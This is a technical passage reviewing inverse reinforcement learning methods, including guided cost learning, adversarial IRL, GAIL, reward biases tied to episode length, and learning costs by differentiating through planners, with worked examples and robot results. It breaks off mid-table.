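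*Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* replaces the loss with an upper bound. The log of a sum makes it awkward to update the network after each new observation, so the method minimises the average cost of the demonstrations minus that of the samples. The proof of the bound requires costs within fixed limits, which a sigmoid output can enforce. Those limits also keep the loss from decreasing indefinitely, since no demonstration can cost less than the minimum. But the samples no longer have importance weights, so an implausible trajectory counts as much as one the expert might have taken.

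*Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference* (2025) treats each possible reward as a goal and infers which goal the expert had. Z still matters because a goal that makes every trajectory rewarding gives little reason to expect any particular one. The method avoids estimating Z by training a network to predict the goal directly from the trajectory. This approach only helps if the set of goals includes something close to what the expert wanted.

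*rePIRL* (2026) also applies the importance-sampled estimate to language models. It uses expert solutions to learn a reward for the steps of a model's reasoning. It estimates Z from the outputs of a policy trained alongside the reward, with importance weights because that policy isn't yet optimal for the current reward.

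## Guided cost learning

The best background distribution for estimating Z is the model's own distribution over trajectories, which changes whenever the cost does. Finn and colleagues therefore train the sampler and the cost network together. In guided cost learning, a robot attempts the task, the network learns to give the robot's attempts a higher cost than the demonstrations, and the robot adjusts its controller to reduce the new cost. The next attempts come from low-cost regions, whose trajectories contribute most to Z.

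### The loop

The algorithm starts with a controller that either moves at random or roughly follows the average demonstration. Each round then has four steps.

1. Run the current controller on the robot and record a few trajectories (five per round in the simulated tasks).
2. Add them to a pool that holds the trajectories from all earlier rounds.
3. Update the cost network by stochastic gradient descent. Each gradient step uses a small batch of demonstrations and a small batch from the pool, with the demonstrations added to the pool batch so that the loss cannot fall forever.
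4. Use the newest trajectories to improve the controller under the updated cost, with a limit on how far it may change.

The output is a cost function and a controller that performs the task.

Most earlier methods solved the whole planning problem for each candidate cost before changing the cost again. Guided cost learning instead takes one limited step towards a better controller. Gleave and Toyer explain that the controller doesn't have to be optimal at every round because the importance weights correct for the difference between the controller's distribution and the model's. But the weights can only do this for trajectories that some controller has a reasonable chance of producing, so the controller still has to keep improving.

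The robot also needs no extra runs to estimate Z, because the same trajectories train both the cost and the controller.

### Improving the controller without a model

The controller is linear, with different settings at each time step:

u_t = K_t x_t + k_t + noise

Here x_t is the state, u_t is the vector of motor torques, K_t is a matrix and k_t is a vector. For the simulated peg task, with 26 state variables, seven torques and 100 time steps, the matrices K_t and vectors k_t contain 18,900 numbers in total.

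To improve them, the algorithm needs to predict how the robot responds to its torques. It fits a separate linear model for each time step, which predicts the next state from the current state and torques. Five trajectories alone are far too few to fit these models, since each predicted variable has 33 inputs. But neighbouring time steps behave similarly, so the algorithm first fits a rough model to the transitions from all rounds and uses it as a prior for the separate fits. The rough model is a mixture of Gaussians, which can represent different behaviour in different regions, such as before and after the peg touches the table.

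The linear-quadratic regulator (LQR) computes the best linear controller for linear dynamics and a quadratic cost by working backwards from the last time step. The neural cost isn't quadratic, so the algorithm approximates it with a quadratic near the current trajectory.

Both approximations get worse as the robot moves away from the trajectories used to fit them. The algorithm therefore limits the KL divergence between the old and new trajectory distributions. Finn and colleagues add that the limit keeps the controller from adapting too closely to a poor early cost function. They adjust the limit by comparing the improvement the model predicted with the improvement the robot achieved. Both must be measured with the same cost function, because an improved controller can get a worse score if the function has changed.

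The controller also shouldn't simply minimise the cost. It minimises

E_q[c(τ)] − H(q)

where H(q) is the entropy of its trajectory distribution. Suppose there are two possible trajectories, with costs of 0 and 1. Always choosing the first gives 0 − 0 = 0. Choosing it 73% of the time gives an average cost of 0.27 and an entropy of 0.58, so the objective falls to −0.31, which is the lowest value possible. These are also the probabilities that exp(−c)/Z assigns to the two trajectories.

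But a linear controller with Gaussian noise can match exp(−c)/Z only approximately. Its trajectories cluster around one average path, while a neural cost may be low on both sides of a tree. Finn, Christiano and colleagues point out that a sampler trained this way tends to cover only some of the likely outcomes. Its samples would then probably pass the tree on one side, and the estimate of Z would miss much of the contribution from the other.

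### Weights for a pool of old samples

Old trajectories stay in the pool, so the algorithm divides by the average density over all k controllers so far. The factor for trajectory τ_j is

z_j = 1 / [(1/k) Σ_κ q_κ(τ_j)]

and its weight is z_j exp(−c(τ_j)). The denominator is the density of the whole pool, provided each controller contributed equally many trajectories.

Averaging can raise this factor as well as lower it. Suppose there have been ten controllers, and an early one produced a trajectory that the other nine would almost never produce. If the trajectory's density was 0.001 under the early controller, it is 0.0001 in the pool, so z_j is 10,000 instead of 1,000. The larger factor is correct because only a tenth of the pool comes from a controller that explores that region.

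The single Gaussian that Finn and colleagues fit to the demonstrations works badly if the demonstrations form separate groups. In one dimension, suppose half of them lie close to −1 and half close to +1, with a standard deviation of 0.1 within each group. The fitted Gaussian is centred at 0, where there are no demonstrations, and its density at +1 is about an eighth of the true density. If the weights depended on this density alone, demonstrations at +1 would count about eight times too much.

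But using this Gaussian instead of the true densities raised the divergence from the true behaviour by only 18% on the simulated point mass, even though the demonstrations came from four different starting positions.

Finn and colleagues also ran the point-mass test without the entropy term. The controller still learned a good way to do the task, with an average path that was about right, but the variance fell to zero, so it no longer reproduced the variety in the demonstrations. Repeated runs of a controller that always does the same thing add almost nothing to an estimate of Z.

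### A quadratic cost on learned features

The cost network has the form

c(x, u) = ‖A y + b‖² + w_u ‖u‖²

where y is a vector of features that the network computes from the state x. In the simulated tasks, the features come from two hidden layers of ReLU units. Training adjusts the feature network, the matrix A and the vector b. The last term penalises large torques, with a weight w_u that the researchers set by hand. The networks range from about 3,000 parameters for two-dimensional navigation to 16,000 for peg insertion.

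The squares keep every cost at zero or above, so the network can't lower the cost of the demonstrations indefinitely. It could still lower the loss indefinitely by raising the cost of the samples, so the pool batch still has to include the demonstrations.

Training starts from a network that passes its input through unchanged. A ReLU unit discards negative numbers, so the first layer contains two units for each input, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x). An input of −3 becomes 0 and 3, and subtracting the second from the first gives −3 again. The initial cost is therefore close to a quadratic in the state, and training then makes it more complex. Finn and colleagues report that this starting point improved generalisation, but give no numbers.

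### Two penalties on the shape of the cost

Weight decay is a crude way to control a network like this, because equal changes to two weights can have very different effects on the cost. Finn and colleagues instead penalise the way the cost changes along a trajectory. One penalty applies to both demonstrations and samples:

g_lcr(τ) = Σ_t [(c(x_{t+1}) − c(x_t)) − (c(x_t) − c(x_{t−1}))]²

The subscript stands for "locally constant rate". A cost that goes 10, 8, 6, 4 falls by the same amount at every step, so the penalty is zero. A cost that goes 10, 10, 4, 4 starts and ends at the same values, but its penalty is 36 + 36 = 72.

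Sudden jumps like this often indicate overfitting. They also make the cost hard to use, since a controller that starts on the flat part gets no signal about which way to move. The penalty favours a slope that policy optimisation can follow.

The other penalty applies only to demonstrations. It assumes that the expert makes steady progress towards a goal, so the cost should keep falling:

g_mono(τ) = Σ_t [max(0, c(x_t) − c(x_{t−1}) − 1)]²

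Finn and colleagues describe the penalty as encouraging a strict decrease in cost, but the formula as printed is zero unless the cost rises by more than 1 in a single step. A cost that stays flat or rises slowly therefore has no penalty. To match that description, the formula would need +1 instead of −1, so the sign may be a misprint.

The assumption suits tasks such as inserting a peg, which end when the robot reaches a target. It makes less sense for wiping a table or walking, where the expert keeps returning to similar states. Even where the assumption fits, the penalty adds the information that later states are better than earlier ones, which the maximum-entropy model would not have inferred from the demonstrations.

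Finn and colleagues removed each penalty in turn on the simulated reaching and peg tasks, starting from either a random controller or one fitted to the demonstrations. The constant-rate penalty improved the results significantly in all four combinations of task and starting controller, and without it the peg never went into the hole. The monotone penalty helped in three of them. The neural cost therefore depended on a restriction the researchers had chosen in the peg task, although this restriction required far less knowledge of the task than hand-made features.

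### Simulated tasks

The main simulated comparison covered navigation around obstacles, reaching with a three-joint arm, and peg insertion. The true cost for peg insertion combined the squared distance d² to the target with a term in log(d² + α). The squared distance is almost flat near the target, so it barely penalizes an error of a few millimetres, while the logarithm stays steep until the peg is very close.

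Guided cost learning generally reached lower distances than relative entropy IRL and path integral IRL, even though the older methods had extra runs afterwards to optimise the learned cost.

The demonstrations suited guided cost learning well because they came from a policy trained with the same family of algorithms that the method uses to improve its controller. Such a controller could probably reproduce the expert's behaviour easily. The robot experiments used human demonstrations instead.

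### Dishes and almonds

Finn and colleagues tested the method on a PR2, a research robot with two arms. People demonstrated two tasks by moving one of its arms by hand.

In the dish task, the robot had to place a plate gently in a particular slot of a 43 cm rack. The main text lists 25 to 30 demonstrations for each task, but the appendix lists 20 for this one, at nine positions along the rack. The robot then learned to use a tenth position between them. A trial counted as a success if the plate ended up in the right slot unbroken. The researchers also tried a hand-written cost, but it produced a fast, aggressive movement that cracked a plate during training.

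In the other task, the robot had to pour 15 almonds from one cup into another. It had 30 demonstrations with the target cup at different positions in a 28 cm × 13 cm area. The robot could find the target cup only through its camera. A separate network, trained without labels on 3,000 images from the demonstrations, reduced each image to two points, and the cost network received their positions and velocities.

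The table compares relative entropy IRL with two controllers from guided cost learning. "Trained together" is the controller the algorithm produces along with the cost. "Reoptimised" means the researchers kept the learned cost fixed and used it to train another controller. The dish figures are success rates, and the pouring figures are the share of almonds that landed in the target cup.

| Task and cost | Relative entropy IRL | Trained together | Reoptimised |
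|---|---|---|---|
| Dish, neural cost | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Pouring, neural cost | 10% | 84.7% | 34% |
| Pouring, affine cost | 0% | 0% | – |

Guided cost learning used few samples for learning on a real robot. It learned the dish cost from 90 runs of five seconds each, or seven and a half minutes of movement. For pouring, it used 75 runs for one cup position and 130 for another. Relative entropy IRL used more runs, 100 for the dish and 150 for each cup position, so it didn't fail because it had less data.

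The affine cost is a quadratic in the inputs, without learned features. The pouring task shows why that might fail. Suppose the cup should stay upright until it is 5 cm from the target and then tilt, reaching 90° at the target. Under a quadratic cost in tilt and distance d, the best tilt at each distance lies on a straight line. A line that gives 0° at 30 cm and 90° at the target gives 45° at 15 cm, which would spill almonds on the table. A ReLU feature can represent the correct rule, which is a tilt of ReLU(90 − 18d) degrees, with d in centimetres. The real cost also depended on velocity and the camera features, so this is only a likely explanation for the 0%.

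### When the cost works only near the demonstrations

The controller trained alongside the cost got 84.7% of the almonds into the cup, or almost 13 of 15. With the learned cost alone, a controller got 34%, or about five. This drop is a serious problem for the idea that a reward transfers better than a policy.

Finn and colleagues conclude that, for complicated movements, the learned cost tends to explain the demonstrations only locally. As with the cost maps, training gives little information about states that neither the demonstrations nor the samples visit. If the controller reaches such a state during training and its cost is too low, the next updates raise it, but nothing corrects these errors after the cost is frozen.

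They also suggest that running the whole algorithm on a new cup position gives the network more information about how the task can vary. The demonstrations cover few of these variations, and unsuccessful attempts at the new position help the network learn what makes an attempt succeed. The comparison therefore changes two things at once, because the reoptimised controller learns from a fixed cost and that cost has had no training on the new position. The size of the gap is also uncertain, since the results come from two cup positions.

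The dish task had no such gap, but its inputs made generalisation easier. The cost network received the gripper's position relative to the chosen slot, so the same approach to any slot produced the same inputs. In the pouring task, the network had to infer the target's position from the camera features. The dish result is good evidence that a frozen neural cost can train a new controller when the inputs already specify where the target is.

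Finn and colleagues propose keeping the controller and discarding the cost when the cost is too local. This is sensible if the aim is only to perform a task, such as pouring almonds, but the cost is the main thing IRL was supposed to produce. To improve the cost, they suggest training on successive new versions of the task until the pool covers enough of the state space.

Finn and colleagues also tried to learn a cost directly from image pixels and failed, because the problem was too underdetermined. The images in demonstrations can look very different from those in the robot's own attempts, especially when a person is guiding the arm. If the person's hand is visible, for example, a network could give a low cost to any image that shows a hand. This cost would perfectly separate the demonstrations from the robot's attempts but teach the robot nothing about pouring. They suggest using computer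 vision methods that make the features of the two sets of images more similar.

### Using the robot's own successes as demonstrations

The mismatch disappears if the robot provides the demonstrations itself. In *Generalizing Skills with Semi-Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, Finn, Yu and colleagues (2016) first trained a policy in a few settings where they could measure the reward. They then used its behaviour as demonstrations for guided cost learning in a wider range of settings without a reward. The method kept the sampled estimate of Z, the growing pool that included demonstrations, and the squared output of the cost network. It produced a neural network policy instead of a linear controller, although linear controllers still generated the policy's training examples.

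Each of four simulated tasks varied the height of an obstacle, the mass of an arm, the position of a target in an image, or the height of a wall that a cheetah-like robot had to jump. The table gives success rates over a wide range of these variations.

| Task | Original policy | With a learned reward | With the true reward everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | 65% | 79% | 36% |
| Arm | 75% | 98% | 80% |
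| Arm with camera | 69% | 92% | 100% |
| Cheetah jump | 56% | 79% | 86% |

On two tasks, the learned reward led to better policies than the true reward. Finn, Yu and colleagues attribute this to shaping: the learned reward gives more useful guidance on the way to the goal. That makes it useful for training, but it is still a different function from the true reward. The policies were also trained alongside the learned reward, so their success rates don't measure how well a frozen reward would train a new policy.

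The camera task comes closer to learning from pixels, but it avoids much of the difficulty. The reward network received a single image from the start of each attempt, and its visual layers began with weights from the original policy. Training those layers further made little difference.

### Updating the cost after every observation

Guided cost learning processes its data in batches, which is awkward when the expert is an opponent whose goal must be inferred during the encounter. *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 journal paper by Ghanem, Howell and colleagues, still alternates between the cost and the controller but updates the network after each new piece of the demonstration.

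Its upper bound on the loss is a sum of separate terms, one for each observation, so the algorithm can process an observation and discard it. The update is

θ_i = θ_{i−1} − P_i (∇c(demo_i) − ∇c(sample_i))

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the network's weights. The matrix P_i sets the size and direction of the step, replacing a fixed learning rate:

P_i = [(P_{i−1} + Q)⁻¹ + ∇²c(demo_i) − ∇²c(sample_i)]⁻¹

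This is a single step of Newton's method, which takes smaller steps where the loss curves more sharply. The fixed matrix Q prevents P from shrinking to zero, so the network stays responsive to new data. With a single weight and the paper's starting values, P₀ = 0.01 and Q = 0.0001, a difference in curvature of +20 reduces P to 0.0084, and a difference of −20 increases it to 0.0127. The formula does not prevent the difference from falling below −99, which would make P negative and cause the update to increase the loss instead of reducing it.

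The bound can also be loose. If costs range from 0 to 10 and all samples have the same density, the bound's constant adds about 8.6 to the estimate of log Z. When the bound is that far above the loss, lowering the bound doesn't guarantee that the loss falls, so the main evidence for the method is experimental.

Ghanem and colleagues compared their recursive method with guided cost learning on standard simulated control tasks, using one state trajectory from the expert and none of its actions. They scaled rewards so that the expert scores 1. The recursive method averaged 0.99 on balancing a pole, against 0.92 for guided cost learning, and 0.68 against 0.25 on driving a car up a hill. On HalfCheetah, a running task, it scored 0.50 against −0.23, with large variation between runs. They also simulated a radar chasing a moving target that has to infer the radar's objective. The average true reward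 was 925 for the recursive method and 423 for guided cost learning.

These scores are averages over all training episodes, so they reflect learning speed as well as final performance. Ghanem and colleagues also replaced every method's usual policy with an MPPI planner, which keeps the comparison consistent but removes the fitted linear dynamics from guided cost learning. When they also made guided cost learning update after every observation, its HalfCheetah score rose to 0.10 but its pole-balancing score fell to 0.84. Frequent updates alone therefore don't explain the whole advantage.

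The main restriction is the size of P, which has one row and one column for every weight. The 16,000-parameter network for peg insertion would need a matrix with 256 million entries. Ghanem and colleagues used two hidden layers of 16 units for the control tasks and proposed approximating the matrix for larger networks.

### Keeping the cost and the policy in step

Guided cost learning's limited policy step after each reward update has outlasted its linear controllers. *Trust Region Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Diwan, Tateo and colleagues, 2026) also limits the KL divergence between successive policies, but it shortens each reward update until the new policy is optimal for the updated reward. Guided cost learning instead updates the cost before the controller is optimal for it and corrects for the mismatch with importance weights.

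Diwan and colleagues first change the reward by a step of size ε and improve the policy within the limit. They then replace ε with ε/(1 + η), where η measures how strongly the limit constrained the policy. If ε is 0.4 and η is 3, the final reward step is 0.1. They prove that the limited policy is exactly optimal for the reward after this smaller step, provided that the previous policy was optimal for the previous reward and the algorithm is given the exact ratio of the expert's visits to the policy's visits for each state and action. In continuous tasks, the algorithm has to estimate that ratio from data, so the guarantee is only approximate. They report an aggregate score 2.4 times that of leading imitation methods, but they do not describe a comparison with guided cost learning.

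Other recent work drops the explicit cost model. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) presents guided cost learning as an alternative to its own PARED method, which learns from expert-written responses. PARED does not estimate a partition function, and it gets its reward from a classifier on selected features of each response instead of a network that can learn an arbitrary cost.

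## Reward learning as a contest between classifier and policy

In guided cost learning, the cost network learns to separate the demonstrations from the robot's attempts, and the policy learns to produce attempts that are harder to separate. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains in much the same way. Its generator produces samples, and its discriminator, a classifier, outputs the probability D that a sample came from the real data. Finn, Christiano and colleagues proved that if the classifier has a particular form, training it against a policy optimises the same objectives as guided cost learning.

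### A classifier with a cost inside it

Suppose a classifier sees equal numbers of demonstrations, with density p(τ), and policy samples, with density q(τ). The best possible classifier outputs

D*(τ) = p(τ) / (p(τ) + q(τ))

An ordinary GAN trains a network to output this number directly. But a policy usually can compute the probability of its own actions, so q is known and only p has to be learned. Finn, Christiano and colleagues replace p with the maximum-entropy model:

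D(τ) = (exp(−c(τ))/Z) / (exp(−c(τ))/Z + q(τ))

The cost network supplies c, and Z is a single trainable number. The log odds are

log [D/(1 − D)] = −c(τ) − log Z − log q(τ)

so this is a standard binary classifier, except that it subtracts log q before the final sigmoid.

For example, suppose the expert takes route A on 80% of trips and route B on the rest, while the policy takes each half the time. The best classifier outputs 0.8/1.3 = 0.62 for A and 0.2/0.7 = 0.29 for B. Once the policy also takes A 80% of the time, the best output is 0.5 for both. But the cost inside the classifier doesn't have to change. In both cases exp(−c)/Z should be 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B, so B's cost is ln 4 ≈ 1.39 higher than A's.

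### The three steps of the proof

The classifier's loss is

L_D = E_p[−log D] + E_q[−log(1 − D)]

Let μ be the half-and-half mixture of demonstrations and policy samples, and let μ̃ = ½exp(−c)/Z + ½q be the classifier's estimate of the mixture's density. Substituting the formula for D gives

L_D = log Z + E_p[c] − E_q[log q] + 2E_μ[log μ̃] + constant

The first step is to find the best Z. Only log Z and the term with μ̃ depend on it, and setting the derivative to zero gives

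Z = E_μ[exp(−c)/μ̃]

This is the importance-sampled estimate of the partition function from the half-and-half mixture, so training the classifier also estimates Z.

Next comes the gradient with respect to the cost network's weights θ:

∂L_D/∂θ = E_p[∂c/∂θ] − E_μ[(exp(−c)/(Z μ̃)) · ∂c/∂θ]

This is the sampled maximum-entropy gradient again, and the Z from the first step makes the importance weights average to one.

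The last step concerns the policy. GAN researchers use two common losses for the generator, log(1 − D) and −log D, and the proof uses their sum. By the log-odds formula,

E_q[log(1 − D) − log D] = E_q[c] − H(q) + log Z

where H(q) is the entropy of the policy's trajectories. Z is fixed while the policy trains, so the policy minimises expected cost minus entropy, as in guided cost learning.

The proof needs several assumptions:

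- The algorithm can evaluate q. A policy that adds Gaussian noise to its actions makes this easy, but many image generators have no density that anyone can compute.
- Z is at its best value whenever the cost changes.
- The importance weights use the current model as the density of the demonstrations, and the algorithm treats μ̃ as a constant when it differentiates the IRL loss.
- Actions have deterministic outcomes. Finn, Christiano and colleagues note that random outcomes change little, because the transition probabilities cancel, as in relative entropy IRL.

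The equivalence is not exact in general, because it uses the current model as the density of the demonstrations. The estimate of Z, which Finn, Christiano and colleagues call unbiased, is unbiased only if that density is right. In the example with two routes and the original 50/50 policy, suppose the current cost is 0 for A and 1 for B. The true Z is 1.37, but the classifier's best Z is 1.42, even with unlimited data. The gradient for B's cost is −0.039 instead of −0.069, so training moves the cost in the right direction but too slowly. The error disappears once the model matches the demonstrations.

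### From whole trajectories to single transitions

Finn, Christiano and colleagues ran no experiments. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) tested the whole-trajectory classifier in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and found that it learned very poorly.

The trajectory classifier's output is unstable because its log odds add up over every time step. Suppose each step of a trajectory has log odds of 0.05 in favour of the expert. A classifier given one step outputs 0.51, but over 200 steps the log odds reach 10 and the output is 0.99995. Small errors in the cost add up in the same way, so a slight change to the network can move the output from nearly 1 to nearly 0. The importance weights vary just as widely.

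A trajectory classifier also has fewer examples to learn from. Fifty demonstrations of 200 steps each give it 50 positive examples, while a classifier of single steps gets 10,000, although neighbouring steps are similar. Fu and colleagues report that the trajectory classifier overfitted easily and gave the policy a poor signal.

Their method, adversarial IRL (AIRL), classifies one state and action at a time:

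D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / (exp(f(s, a)) + π(a | s))

Here f is a neural network and π(a | s) is the probability that the current policy takes action a. The policy's reward is

log D − log(1 − D) = f(s, a) − log π(a | s)

Averaged over the policy's trajectories, this is the expected total of f plus the policy's entropy, so f plays the part of the reward.

If training succeeds, the policy matches the expert's policy π_E and the best classifier outputs ½ everywhere. Then exp(f) must equal the policy's probability, which gives

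f*(s, a) = log π_E(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

The right-hand side is the advantage, which is the action's Q-value minus the soft value of the state. For two actions with Q-values of 1 and 0, f is −0.31 and −1.31. In a second state where the Q-values are 101 and 100, f is the same. It ranks the actions within each state but doesn't show that the second state is worth 100 more. The advantage also depends on what happens later in the training environment, so Fu and colleagues split f into a reward and a shaping term.

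Working with single steps weakens the link to maximum-entropy IRL. The trajectory weights correct for a policy that reaches the wrong states or takes the wrong actions, while AIRL's weights correct only for the choice of action within a state. AIRL's gradient therefore matches the maximum-entropy gradient only when the policy is already optimal for f, as Fu and colleagues acknowledge in their derivation. Otherwise the gradient is biased, but AIRL avoids weights that multiply over hundreds of steps.

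The exchange worked well in their tests. Each method had the same number of samples and 50 demonstrations from a trained policy, and the scores are averages over five runs.

| | Pendulum | Swimmer | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random policy | −654.5 | −11.5 | −108.1 |
| Whole-trajectory classifier | −261.5 | −10.6 | 460.6 |
| AIRL | −204.7 | 139.1 | 1,238.6 |
| Expert | −179.6 | 141.1 | 1,537.9 |

On Swimmer, a simulated swimming robot, the policy trained with the trajectory classifier scored no better than chance, while AIRL's policy almost matched the expert. These scores are for the policies trained alongside f, not new policies trained on a frozen f.

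### Why adversarial imitation leaves no reward behind

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, question whether imitation needs a reward. They argue that learning a cost and then optimising it is an indirect way to act like the expert. They prove that IRL with no restriction on the cost, followed by reinforcement learning, produces a policy with the same occupancy measure as the expert, meaning that it visits each state-action pair with the same discounted frequency. The cost only enforces this match, as a Lagrange multiplier enforces a constraint.

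Matching the expert's occupancy measure exactly is a bad idea with limited data, because the policy could never take an action missing from the demonstrations. Ho and Ermon therefore penalise certain cost functions, and choose the penalty so that the policy minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence between its occupancy measure and the expert's. This divergence is a smooth measure of the difference between two distributions, and an ordinary classifier can estimate it. Their method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), alternates between a gradient step for the classifier and a step of limited size for the policy.

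GAIL imitates well. On a simulated humanoid, it matched the expert with every amount of data that Ho and Ermon tried, while behaviour cloning never got above 60% of the expert's performance. Fu and colleagues found that GAIL and AIRL imitate almost equally well, with GAIL slightly ahead on Ant and slightly behind on Pendulum.

AIRL and GAIL differ in what the network represents after training. If the policy matches the expert, both classifiers output ½ everywhere. AIRL's formula includes the policy's probability as a separate term, so f must still equal log π_E to produce that ½. GAIL's classifier has no such term, so the network itself outputs ½ for every state and action. In the example with two routes, its outputs go from 0.62 and 0.29 to 0.5 and 0.5, which no longer reflect the expert's preference for A. A new policy trained on this output would get the same reward whatever it did.

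Stopping training early doesn't solve the problem. Before the policy matches the expert, the classifier's output varies, but it depends on the policy's current mistakes as well as on the expert. The output is also a ratio of visit frequencies, and *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that these depend on the environment's dynamics. Finn, Christiano and colleagues conclude that GAIL's cost cannot be recovered, which is why users discard the classifier and keep the policy.

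### Rewards that favour long or short episodes

A policy can also do well in these contests for reasons unrelated to the demonstrations. Programmers have several ways to turn D into a reward, and the choice matters when the agent's behaviour affects the length of an episode:

- −log(1 − D) is never negative, so every extra step adds reward or at worst nothing.
- log D is never positive, so every extra step costs something or at best nothing.
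- log D − log(1 − D), the reward in AIRL, can have either sign.

Most implementations give the agent zero reward after an episode ends. If the rewards during the episode are positive, the agent tries to prolong it to collect more. It has an incentive to end the episode early if they are negative. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) shows that this bias can outweigh what the classifier has learned.

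Their example has a start state, a middle state and a goal. The expert goes from start to middle to goal. Another policy goes from start to middle, back to start, to middle again and then to the goal. The best classifier between the two gives D = ½ for the step from start to middle, ⅔ for the step to the goal, and 0 for the step back. With the reward −log(1 − D), these steps are worth 0.69, 1.10 and 0. At a discount factor of 0.99, the expert's path earns 0.69 + 1.09 = 1.78, while the looping path earns 0.69 + 0 + 0.68 + 1.07 = 2.44. The classifier correctly identifies the step back as one the expert never takes, but the agent receives no penalty for it and then collects the reward for the step to the middle a second time.

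In *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020) analyze an agent trained with a perfect classifier that gives a fixed reward for expert actions and nothing for others. They calculate that the agent prefers to loop just before the goal whenever the discount factor is above 0.618, and researchers usually set it close to 1.

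Kostrikov and colleagues tested how much the bias alone can achieve by fixing the classifier's output at ½ and using no demonstrations. The task was Hopper, in which a simulated one-legged robot hops forward and the episode ends if it falls. With a constant positive reward, the agent reached about a third of the expert's score and beat behaviour cloning. A good score on Hopper is therefore weak evidence that a method has learned anything about the expert.

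AIRL's reward has a milder version of the problem. Early in training, the classifier easily distinguishes the policy's behaviour from the expert's. If its output D is 0.1, the reward is log(0.1/0.9) ≈ −2.2 per step, so the agent may learn to end episodes quickly before it learns to imitate the expert.

Kostrikov and colleagues repair this by learning a reward for what comes after the end. They treat a finished episode as if the agent had entered an absorbing state, which it never leaves, and add this state to both the demonstrations and the policy's samples. The classifier then assigns it a reward r_a like any other state. The return from the last step becomes

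R_T = r(s_T, a_T) + γ r_a / (1 − γ)

In the three-state example, the expert reaches the absorbing state two steps sooner and collects r_a for those two steps. If the other rewards stay the same, the direct path wins when r_a is above 0.34. A classifier that outputs ½ for the absorbing state gives it 0.69, which is enough. (In practice, computing the return with this formula was much less stable than letting the reinforcement learning algorithm estimate it.)

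One test of the repair used a simulated robot arm that had to reach a block as quickly as possible or push one block next to another. People gave 600 demonstrations in virtual reality. The agent failed completely with the reward −log(1 − D) and no absorbing state, but it quickly learned to imitate the demonstrations once the repair was added.

The repair is less convincing when an episode can end in several ways. Jena and colleagues tested it on five grid tasks, three of which could also end in failure. The table gives success rates.

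| Reward | Empty room | Locked door | Four doors | Red door, then blue | Lava |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| log D | 100% | 100% | 93% | 83% | 85% |
| Learned absorbing reward | 100% | 83% | 26% | 70% | 76% |
| log D − log(1 − D) | 100% | 100% | 97% | 91% | 97% |

In the four-door task, opening any door ends the episode, but only the red door is correct. The repaired method scored 26%, about the same as picking a door at random. Jena and colleagues explain that every ending leads to the same absorbing state, so a large reward there can outweigh the difference between the right door and a wrong one.

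They recommend log D − log(1 − D) instead. But the expert finishes quickly in all five tasks, so an early bias towards ending episodes does less harm than it would on Hopper. They also used their own version of the repaired method and only three random seeds. The results show a weakness in the absorbing-state repair, but not that AIRL's reward is unbiased in general.

Two implementations of the same algorithm can even have opposite biases. In *DERAIL*, Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020) ran three public implementations of GAIL on two tiny tasks in which the agent can end the episode or continue for up to ten steps. Each step gives a reward of +1 in one task and −1 in the other. Over 15 seeds, two implementations matched the expert when it was best to continue and did worse than random when it was best to stop. The third did the reverse. Fixed-length episodes remove this confounder because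 the agent collects the same number of rewards whatever it does.

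## Learning a cost by differentiating through a planner

Another way to train a cost network is to backpropagate the difference between the plan and the demonstration through the planner, which requires neither a partition function nor a classifier. This works only if the plan has a useful derivative with respect to the cost.

### One optimisation inside another

The problem has two levels. The inner level is planning:

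u*(θ) = argmin_u C(u; θ)

Here u is a plan, such as a sequence of steering commands, and C is its total cost under a network with weights θ. The outer level is learning, which looks for the θ that minimises

L(θ) = ℓ(u*(θ), u_demo)

where ℓ is the distance between the plan and the demonstration. By the chain rule, the gradient is ∂ℓ/∂u* times du*/dθ. The first factor is easy to compute. The second is how much the best plan moves when a weight changes, and it is harder because an argmin is the result of a search.

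Suppose the planner chooses a single number u to minimise

C(u) = q(1 + u)² + u²

The first term pulls u towards −1, the second pulls it towards 0, and q is the weight to learn. Setting the derivative 2q(1 + u) + 2u to zero gives u = −q/(1 + q). The expert chose −0.8. At q = 1 the plan is −0.5, and its derivative is

du/dq = −1/(1 + q)² = −0.25

If the loss is half the squared error, ½(u + 0.8)², its gradient with respect to q is 0.3 × (−0.25) = −0.075. Gradient descent therefore raises q toward 4, where the plan is −0.8.

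Multiplying both cost weights by ten doesn't change the plan, so the demonstration determines only their ratio. A network that outputs both weights could fit the expert with 4 and 1, or with 400 and 100.

The derivative also shrinks as q grows, in proportion to 1/(1 + q)². If training starts at q = 99, the plan is −0.99, which is wrong by 0.19, but the gradient is only 0.000019. With a step size of 1, training would take tens of thousands of steps to lower q by 1.

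### Unrolling the planner

Few real planners have a formula like −q/(1 + q). Most improve a plan step by step. Unrolling treats each step as a layer of the network and backpropagates through all of them.

In the example, let the planner start at u = 0 and use gradient descent with a step size of 0.05:

u_{k+1} = u_k − 0.05 [2q(1 + u_k) + 2u_k]

Differentiating through every step of the planner gives the exact derivative of the plan it returns, even if it stopped early. But backpropagation has to store every intermediate plan, so memory use grows with the number of steps.

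Training also fits the cost to the unfinished plan. After one planning step the plan is −0.1q, which matches the expert's −0.8 when q = 8. With that cost, a planner run to convergence would return −0.89.

### Differentiating the optimality condition

The other exact method uses only the final plan. At the minimum, the slope F(u, q) = 2q(1 + u) + 2u is zero, and it must still be zero after q changes slightly and the planner finds the new minimum. The effects of the two changes on F therefore cancel, which gives

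du/dq = −(∂F/∂q) / (∂F/∂u) = −2(1 + u) / (2q + 2)

At q = 1 and u = −0.5 this equals −0.25, as before. This method is called implicit differentiation. Its memory use doesn't depend on how many steps the planner took, and the planner may use operations that have no derivative.

However, the formula is only valid at the minimum. The table shows both derivatives at q = 1 if the planner stops early.

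| Planner steps | Plan | Unrolled derivative | Implicit derivative |
|---|---|---|---|
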